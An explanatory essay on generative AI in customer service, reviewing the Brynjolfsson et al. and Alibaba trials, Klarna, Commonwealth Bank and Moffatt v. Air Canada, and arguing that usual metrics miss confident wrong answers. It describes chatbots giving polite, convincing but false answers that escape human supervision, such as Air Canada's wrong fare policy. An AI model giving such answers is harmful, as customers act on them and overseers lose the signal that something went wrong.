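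*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a company that sells business software to small firms. Most worked in the Philippines. An AI tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies and links to the company's technical documentation.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Two trainers ran all the training sessions, so agents on the same team often got access in different months. This let the researchers use a difference-in-differences design, with agents who didn't have the tool yet as the comparison group.

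| Measure | Average before AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 min | −3.7 min (8.5%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | −0.1 points, practically no change |

Nearly all of the gain came from speed. Agents completed 15% more chats per hour, partly by handling more at once, and resolved about the same share of them.

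The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour. The most skilled fifth didn't resolve significantly more, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may have distracted these agents, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. But highly skilled agents, like the others, followed more of its suggestions over time.

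On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions, but that figure doesn't show whether the suggestions they rejected were wrong or just unnecessary.

### Whether a wrong answer would show up

The company uses an algorithm to decide whether an agent has resolved an issue, based on the text of the chat and the customer's later contacts. The algorithm can detect a wrong answer if the customer notices it and comes back, but would probably miss one that the customer believed.

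Half of the chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access. An agent might tell a business owner to withhold too little payroll tax. The owner thanks the agent, gives a good rating and learns of the error months later, when the tax authority sends a penalty notice. By then the owner may call an accountant instead of the software company. That chat could count as a success on every measure in the table.

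Customers also asked for a manager almost 25% less often with AI, down from about 6% of chats. Asking for a manager is one of the few checks a customer can make. They may have asked less often because the answers were better, or because wrong answers sounded more convincing. The tool's developers had trained it to favour replies that express empathy.

This doesn't mean wrong answers were common. The tool probably prevented some by making no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic. Only a blind audit of chats with and without AI would show how many remained.

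### How often agents edit suggestions

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 5,940 customer service agents on Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. All the agents had less than a year's experience. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The trial recorded what agents did with each suggestion.

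Agents with the assistant used its suggestions in 21.5% of chats. They sent about four in five of those suggestions unchanged (17.1% of chats) and edited the rest (4.4%). The share of chats with unchanged suggestions rose during the trial, while the share with edited ones stayed roughly constant.

Agents were only slightly more likely to use good AI suggestions than bad ones. They used the suggestion 22.8% of the time when the AI's diagnosis matched the category they recorded at the end of the chat, and 19.1% of the time when it didn't. They took six to eight seconds on average to decide, which is enough time to read two lines of text but not to investigate much.

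The comparison probably understates how well agents screened the suggestions. Ni and colleagues worked out the AI's diagnosis from keywords and counted many generic suggestions as mismatches, even though an agent who sends "How may I help you?" hasn't made a mistake.

Agents may also misjudge when they rely on the AI most. In a survey five months later, 67% said they tended to follow it when they were busy, but in the trial's records, they used it slightly less when they were handling more chats at once.

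Customers did some of the checking. When agents used the assistant, customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and gave more brief replies such as "yes" or "okay". Having customers check a diagnosis can be efficient, since they know what is wrong with their order. But they may not know the refund rules, so an "okay" is much weaker evidence for the proposed solution than for the diagnosis.

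### Faster chats, the same number of repeat contacts

Access to the assistant made chats 1.1% shorter and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days, and the assistant had no measurable effect on that rate. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't change what agents were authorized to do, such as approve refunds.

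Repeat contacts are a useful measure of errors because companies record these contacts automatically and the count doesn't depend on how friendly the agent was. By this measure, the assistant did not increase the errors that reached customers, on average. But some customers contact the company again only to ask where their refund is, and others never contact it again even though their problem remains.

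The results were worse for the fifth of agents rated highest before the trial. Access to the assistant lowered their ratings by 0.28 points and raised their repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. Skipped checking doesn't seem to be the reason, because they used suggestions in only 18% of chats, against 39% for the lowest-rated fifth. They spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly, and Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents worked.

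Some of this decline may be unrelated to AI. Agents with unusually high ratings in one month tend to fall back the next, and those with unusually low ratings tend to recover. The reported regressions don't appear to include a separate time trend for each group of agents, so the assistant's estimated effect could include this drift. The lowest-rated group's estimated gain, 0.81 points, is almost the same as its before-and-after change of 0.80. Comparing each group with equally rated agents who had no assistant would separate the assistant's effect from the drift.

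Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the same drift in issues resolved per hour and found little sign of it. That check doesn't cover the small declines in quality among their most skilled agents.

### When shorter calls save nothing

A company can shorten its calls and close more tickets without solving problems any faster. Suppose each call takes t minutes, and a share r of calls leave the problem unsolved, so that the customer calls again. If repeat calls are as long and as likely to fail as first calls, the average time spent on each problem is

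t / (1 − r)

Here is a hypothetical call centre before and after it introduces AI:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a call | 10 min | 8 min |
| Calls that lead to another call | 20% | 36% |
| Calls per problem | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Staff time per problem | 12.5 min | 12.5 min |
| Tickets closed per hour | 6 | 7.5 |
| Problems solved per hour | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Calls are 20% shorter and each agent closes 25% more tickets, but the staff solve no more problems than before. Customers are worse off because they have to call more often. If they wait five minutes on hold each time, each problem now takes them an extra minute and a half.

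The company's figures look even better if some customers give up. Suppose half the customers with an unsolved problem don't call again. The repeat rate is then 18%, lower than before AI, and staff time falls to 9.8 minutes per problem. All the usual measures improve even though more than a fifth of customers never get their problem solved.

At Alibaba, a rise in repeat contacts from 38% to 38.7% would have cancelled the 1.1% time saving. A rise that large is unlikely, because the trial's margin of error was about 0.4 percentage points. The average saving therefore doesn't seem to have come from leaving more problems unsolved, unless more customers gave up or didn't notice an error within three days.

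### AI that answers customers directly

Alibaba has also tested AI that handles whole chats under human supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that when the AI couldn't solve a problem and a person stepped in, repeat contacts and ratings were about the same as in chats that people handled throughout. These chats took longer, so restoring the quality took some time.

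Customers gave ratings 0.86 points lower when no person stepped in. The paper attributes the drop mainly to how the AI communicated, rather than to a failure to solve problems. That is plausible, since ratings and repeat contacts also did not move together in Alibaba's trial of suggested replies.

But this kind of supervision works only if a person or an algorithm notices that something has gone wrong. Frustrated customers and requests the AI can't handle are easy to notice, whereas a polite, confident and wrong answer may give nobody a reason to step in. If the customer believes the answer, the chat looks like a success.

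### Klarna's return to human agents

In February 2024, the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders that the assistant did the work of 700 employees, Finextra reports.

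In May 2025 Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, which led to "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a new group of remote human agents, and he said customers should always be able to reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

Klarna kept its AI assistant, though, and it still handled two thirds of inquiries in 2025. The new human agents were meant to replace workers at outside contractors. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

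Klarna also said in 2025 that repeat issues had dropped by 25% since it launched the assistant. This could be true even if quality had fallen. Siemiatkowski may have meant that customers disliked the service, as they seem to have at Alibaba, or some customers may have given up. Interpreting the 25% requires knowing how Klarna counts people who leave a chat without an answer.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

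In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It said its investment in technology was making it "easier and faster" for customers to get help, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

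The bank reversed the decision in August. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it said that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees. The Market Online reports that calls had increased, and that managers had arranged overtime and put team leaders back on the phones.

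Even the bank's figure doesn't seem to justify the cuts. If the 45 employees each worked 38 hours a week, they worked 1,710 hours in total, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. Breaks, training and work between calls take up some of that time, but the average call would still have to be very long for the bot to replace all 45 people.

The bank and the staff could both have been right about the number of calls, because the bot may have handled 2,000 calls a week while demand grew by more than that. Some of the extra calls may also have come from customers the bot failed to help, but the bank didn't mention wrong answers in its statement. To find out, the bank would have to count how many people called again about the same problem after speaking to the bot.

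### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in favour of a customer who had received a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy ruled out applications after travel.

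The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there. It also argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, which in effect made checking the chatbot's answers the airline's job.

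Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The damages covered the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced fares. They didn't cover the hours Moffatt spent on emails and the claim, so the ruling moved only part of the risk back to the company.

Without the ruling, Air Canada would have profited from its chatbot's error. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price, so the airline sold two tickets because of the wrong answer. A company in that position has little financial reason to check its chatbot unless customers complain or courts intervene.

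The usual measures would probably also have missed the error. Moffatt believed the answer and first applied for the refund six days later, using a form. A company that counted only repeat chats within three days, as Alibaba does, would have recorded the problem as solved.

The case is weak evidence of how often today's AI gives wrong answers, because the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system it used. The case may not have much legal influence either. National Magazine commented that small-claims courts probably won't set the rules on companies' liability for AI.

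The decision came 15 months after Moffatt first applied for the refund. Many customers seeking a few hundred dollars would give up long before then, and the company would never have to pay them for its mistake.
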